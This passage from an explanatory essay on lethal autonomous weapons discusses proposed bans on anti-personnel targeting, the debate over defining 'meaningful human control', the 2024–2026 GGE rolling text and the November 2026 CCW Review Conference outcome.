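In 1997 many states drew a similar line when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Minor and the ICRC both adapt the language of that ban for weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people. The GGE's 2026 draft contained no such prohibition, so the ICRC proposed adding one. The ICRC (2026) reported that in November the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, again called for the prohibition.

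#### Outside armed conflict

IHL governs only armed conflict, so the argument about stretched attacks does not cover a police force that buys an armed robot, but human rights law does. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that police may use lethal force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and as a last resort to protect life. In war, a soldier may be a lawful target simply for being an enemy combatant, and a target profile might approximate that status. It is much harder to see how a profile could represent a last resort, which depends on whether anyone has tried to calm the situation first. The person facing the machine may also not know how to show that they pose no threat.

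Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever interpret people as well as people do. This prediction about technology is the least secure part of its case. For policing, it wants a treaty that requires control over the "use of force", since a rule about attacks would cover only war. Minor similarly argued in 2025 that a ban on targeting people would have to apply in all circumstances to deal with the human rights concerns. In August 2024, she told the GGE that its rolling text did not address human rights law at all.

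#### The case against the ban

Military powers that oppose new rules point to possible humanitarian benefits of autonomy, according to the law article *Autonomous Weapons*. This argument can be strong in cases like the trench example, where the commander's alternative may be artillery, which cannot recognise surrender either and may hit the village behind the trench. If the autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians, the duty to take precautions seems to favour it, and a ban would push the commander towards artillery.

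Another problem is that a state's enemies may not join a treaty. Le Poidevin noted that European states had recently left the landmine treaty over Russian threats. The ICRC itself admits that military powers are reluctant to renounce a weapon before their potential adversaries do. It concludes that states should act early, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them.

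In response to the claimed humanitarian benefits, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* says that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, while today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a reason to distrust the promise, but it does not compare an autonomous weapon with the artillery it might replace. The point about surrender is a better answer, because a gun crew can cease fire when an observer sees that the soldiers in the trench have given up, whereas an autonomous weapon may keep targeting them one by one.

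Engineers might one day build a machine that recognises surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do. That would weaken the ICRC's legal case for the ban but not Minor's objection about dignity, which doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Her supporters would still have to explain why it is worse to die because a sensor matched a body shape than because a gunner shelled a map square, and why the ban should protect a soldier on foot but not a tank crew killed because a sensor matched their vehicle.

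## Is the term too vague to become law?

A ban on weapons that target people would be easy to write, but a rule requiring meaningful human control is harder because someone has to decide how much control is enough. Critics raised this problem within two years of Article 36 introducing the phrase, and some of them want human control as much as Minor does.

### What the critics object to

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a clear definition the term could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In that case, diplomats would at best argue about what "meaningful" means, and at worst write an undefined phrase into international texts and make bad policy with it.

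Supporters disagreed about what the phrase was for. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that armies can obey existing law. Others saw it as an extra rule, under which a weapon could meet every existing requirement and still be illegal. If two governments with these different views signed the same text, only one would think it had taken on a new duty.

They also disagreed about what control requires. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want limits on military robots, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". The commander must be able to react to any changes since the planning stage and suspend the attack quickly. The Dutch government thought that commanders could exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage. A loitering munition that nobody can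 recall after launch could therefore meet the Dutch standard but not ICRAC's.

Horowitz and Scharre considered ICRAC's standard unrealistic. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and even a rock can't be called back once it is thrown. They argued that a definition would be useless if it outlawed weapons armies already use without controversy. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, but is still in control because the pilot knows how the missile works and makes an informed decision to fire it.

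They preferred Article 36's more modest demand for "adequate" information, and proposed three components of their own:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and armies train its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

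Horowitz and Scharre's definition is close to Article 36's account, but none of its components limits time or area. They mention such limits only as aspects of controllability that others had raised. They also judge information by whether it lets people act lawfully, so a government that thinks existing law is enough could adopt their definition without changing anything.

A more troubling objection is that operators may be unable to exercise control however well a treaty defines it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, made this case in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021). She also said it was unclear what the usual elements of control mean across different contexts, but her main argument concerns how AI affects the person who is supposed to be in charge.

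Minor gives three reasons why an operator may satisfy a formal definition of control without making a moral decision. People working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. They also often cannot follow how the system reached its result. Researchers found, for example, that a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background. Finally, armies buy these systems for speed, which can leave an operator only seconds to choose from a machine's list. The US Army wanted its ATLAS targeting system to help crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand.

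### How Article 36 replies

The fullest reply to the charge of vagueness is in the unsigned discussion paper of November 2017. In her evidence to the House of Lords, Minor does not answer any academic critic by name.

Article 36 called "meaningful" a placeholder for the recognition that some human control is necessary and that states still have to work out how much. Other words would do, and governments were already using them. Germany and France had used "sufficient" control, South Africa "necessary" control, and Canada meaningful human control "or appropriate human judgement". Article 36 saw small differences between these terms. "Meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity, whereas "sufficient" suggests a minimum. But each term leaves open what the control must consist of.

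This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the word "meaningful" in particular. Horowitz and Scharre's own definition depends on "sufficient information" and "effective control", which someone would also have to define. But the answer does not address their broader complaint that states might adopt the placeholder and never replace it.

Article 36 proposed treating human control as a broad principle and giving it content through subsidiary tests, the questions for weapon reviewers described earlier. A short treaty could then state the general duty, and officials would judge each new technology against it, including technologies nobody had foreseen when states signed. Article 36 contrasted this with defining the weapons themselves. In 2017 some states used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for a wide class of weapons, only some of them unacceptable, while others used the term only for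 the unacceptable ones. Article 36 thought the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons could fall in the same place under either definition, since it depends on whether people have enough control.

General standards of this kind are common in the law of war. The proportionality rule gives no figure for "excessive" harm, and the precautions rule does not define "feasible". It would be odd to reject a rule on human control for being no more exact than these. But armies still disagree over "excessive" after decades of argument, even with manuals and court cases to draw on, and a new standard would start without that experience or guidance.

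The 2017 paper also has a weakness, which Article 36 acknowledged, in that its framework "does not indicate clear lines" between sufficient and insufficient control. The tests ask whether a profile is "specific enough" and whether users can "sufficiently" constrain the area, so they leave open much of the original question of how much control is enough. For the invented loitering munition described earlier, one country's reviewers might accept an expected 0.01 unintended matches per attack and another's might accept 1. Both could say they had considered every question on Article 36's list, and neither would have to explain its answer because states do not have to publish their reviews.

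The tests still narrow the disagreement, because officials can check how many square kilometres a commander is able to assess. A treaty could draw a clearer line, for example by requiring a person to approve every target unless states had agreed an exception, as they might for missile defence. But states would have to negotiate each exception and revise the list as weapons changed.

Article 36's approach deals with only part of Schwarz's argument. A ban on systems that users cannot adequately understand would help with opaque ones. But Schwarz is mainly concerned with systems that still have a person in the loop, and many of those are decision-support systems, which Minor's treaty would leave to other rules.

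### The questions for the British government

In her 2023 evidence, Minor used the tests on Britain, which had chosen a vague phrase of its own. Its policy on AI in defence said it would be unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor welcomed this statement and considered the phrase similar in content to meaningful human control, but said the policy lacked detail. She then asked the government Moyes's 2019 questions, which Article 36 had already asked it to answer.

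The first group asks whether the following would be acceptable, where sensors determine when and where a system applies force without further human involvement:

- The designers intend the system to identify people as targets by their biometrics.
- The system identifies groups of people as targets by perceived race, gender or age.
- The characteristics that mark something as a target can change after activation, without a person certifying the change.
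- Users know what the system is meant to target but not which physical characteristics will trigger it, as can happen when machine learning has produced the profile.
- Users do not understand what else the system might identify as a target.

These questions are hard to dodge because each calls for a yes or a no. Either answer about the fourth situation would give Parliament more information than the phrase "context-appropriate involvement" does. If a minister called the situation unacceptable, Britain would have ruled out some uses of machine learning. If the minister called it acceptable, it would be clear that "context-appropriate involvement" does not require users to know what triggers the weapon.

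The second group consists of seven statements, and the government is asked whether they are reasonable. Some are easy to accept. Few governments would deny that users should control the area and duration of a search so that they "can fulfil their legal obligations", and a government could add that its forces already do so. Accepting others would limit how a government could use its weapons. One is that a system that will target both certain civilian and certain military objects should not be used where the two are intermingled. This would rule out using a weapon triggered by any warm lorry engine on a road that the army shares with farmers.

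Another statement makes human users "fully responsible" for verifying the risk to civilians. Horowitz and Scharre, however, describe responsibility in existing operations as shared. A pilot may drop a bomb on a target that other people chose and checked, and each person involved answers for their own part. The two views are compatible if "users" means everyone involved in the attack, but a treaty would have to define the word that way.

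### Control in the rolling text

States began to specify what the phrase means themselves in 2024. The Netherlands, which chaired the GGE, issued a version of the rolling text dated 26 July, and Article 36 annotated it for delegates in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*. The paper names no author but lists Minor and Moyes as contacts.

The draft avoided the word "meaningful". It would have prohibited systems that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", and it listed what states must do to keep the rest lawful:

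- limit the types of target a system can engage;
- limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation;
- limit the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot modify its own mission parameters without appropriate control and human judgement;
- train and instruct the operators.

Article 36 had been asking for most of this, and it welcomed the limits. It explained that restricting the types of target can reduce the number of civilian vehicles that happen to fit a target profile. The draft treated an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism as one way to limit an operation, but Article 36 warned delegates not to see these as a solution in themselves. The draft also counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported this because a state could otherwise add a button to an autonomous weapon and claim that a person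 was operating it.

User understanding had a less secure place in the draft, which required training and said that a system's effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Article 36 wanted states to treat both as parts of one overarching requirement that users functionally understand the system and the place where they are using it. Minor complained to the GGE about this gap that August. By the March 2026 session, for which states had a December 2025 draft, the text had gained support for users' understanding but lost the words on predictable and explainable effects.

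The wording of the central phrase was also still in dispute. The rolling text had come to use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control". The United States had long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive.

Article 36 had said that the choice among "meaningful", "sufficient" and "necessary" mattered little, but removing the word "control" matters more. A commander might think carefully before launching a weapon that will roam for a day and cannot be recalled. The commander has exercised judgement, perhaps very good judgement, but has little control over what the weapon strikes. A rule that mentions only judgement would make such an attack easier to defend.

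Support for the draft grew anyway. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and Minor counted 46 that November. By 4 September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots.

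The GGE adopted its final report that same day, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, dates the agreement to the next day, a Saturday, and says nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The blog post's subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?", suggests that the old worry about meaningful human control now also applies to the definition of the weapons.

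The provisions on control fared worse. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21 whose title refers to a lowered threshold for "human control", reported in October that phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was milder, finding that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In its comments of July 2024, Article 36 had expected the CCW to weaken the text and never to conclude a treaty. It was wrong to expect this within a single session, but its prediction that the text would be weakened has held up well.

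### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Review Conference, which could have opened negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed doing so. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is detailed but comes from one side. A clear majority first backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text, and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.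 On Friday night the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

At about two in the morning, the proposed text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

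States therefore agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could also be seen less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

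Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already deploying the technology and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Although Schwarz doubts whether people can control such systems, she was just as disappointed and called the result a "damp squib".

Vagueness does not explain this outcome very well. The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" reportedly held up agreement on the last night, and Russia understood what they meant. A precise definition of meaningful human control would not have helped with a government that refused to negotiate any rules.

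Minor has long recommended negotiating a treaty in the UN General Assembly, which can proceed by majority vote, so no single state could block wording there. The Assembly has produced weapons treaties before, and it can proceed even if some military powers stay away. But the participating states would still have to decide how much understanding is sufficient, and how long and over how wide an area a weapon may search, which the July 2024 draft left open.
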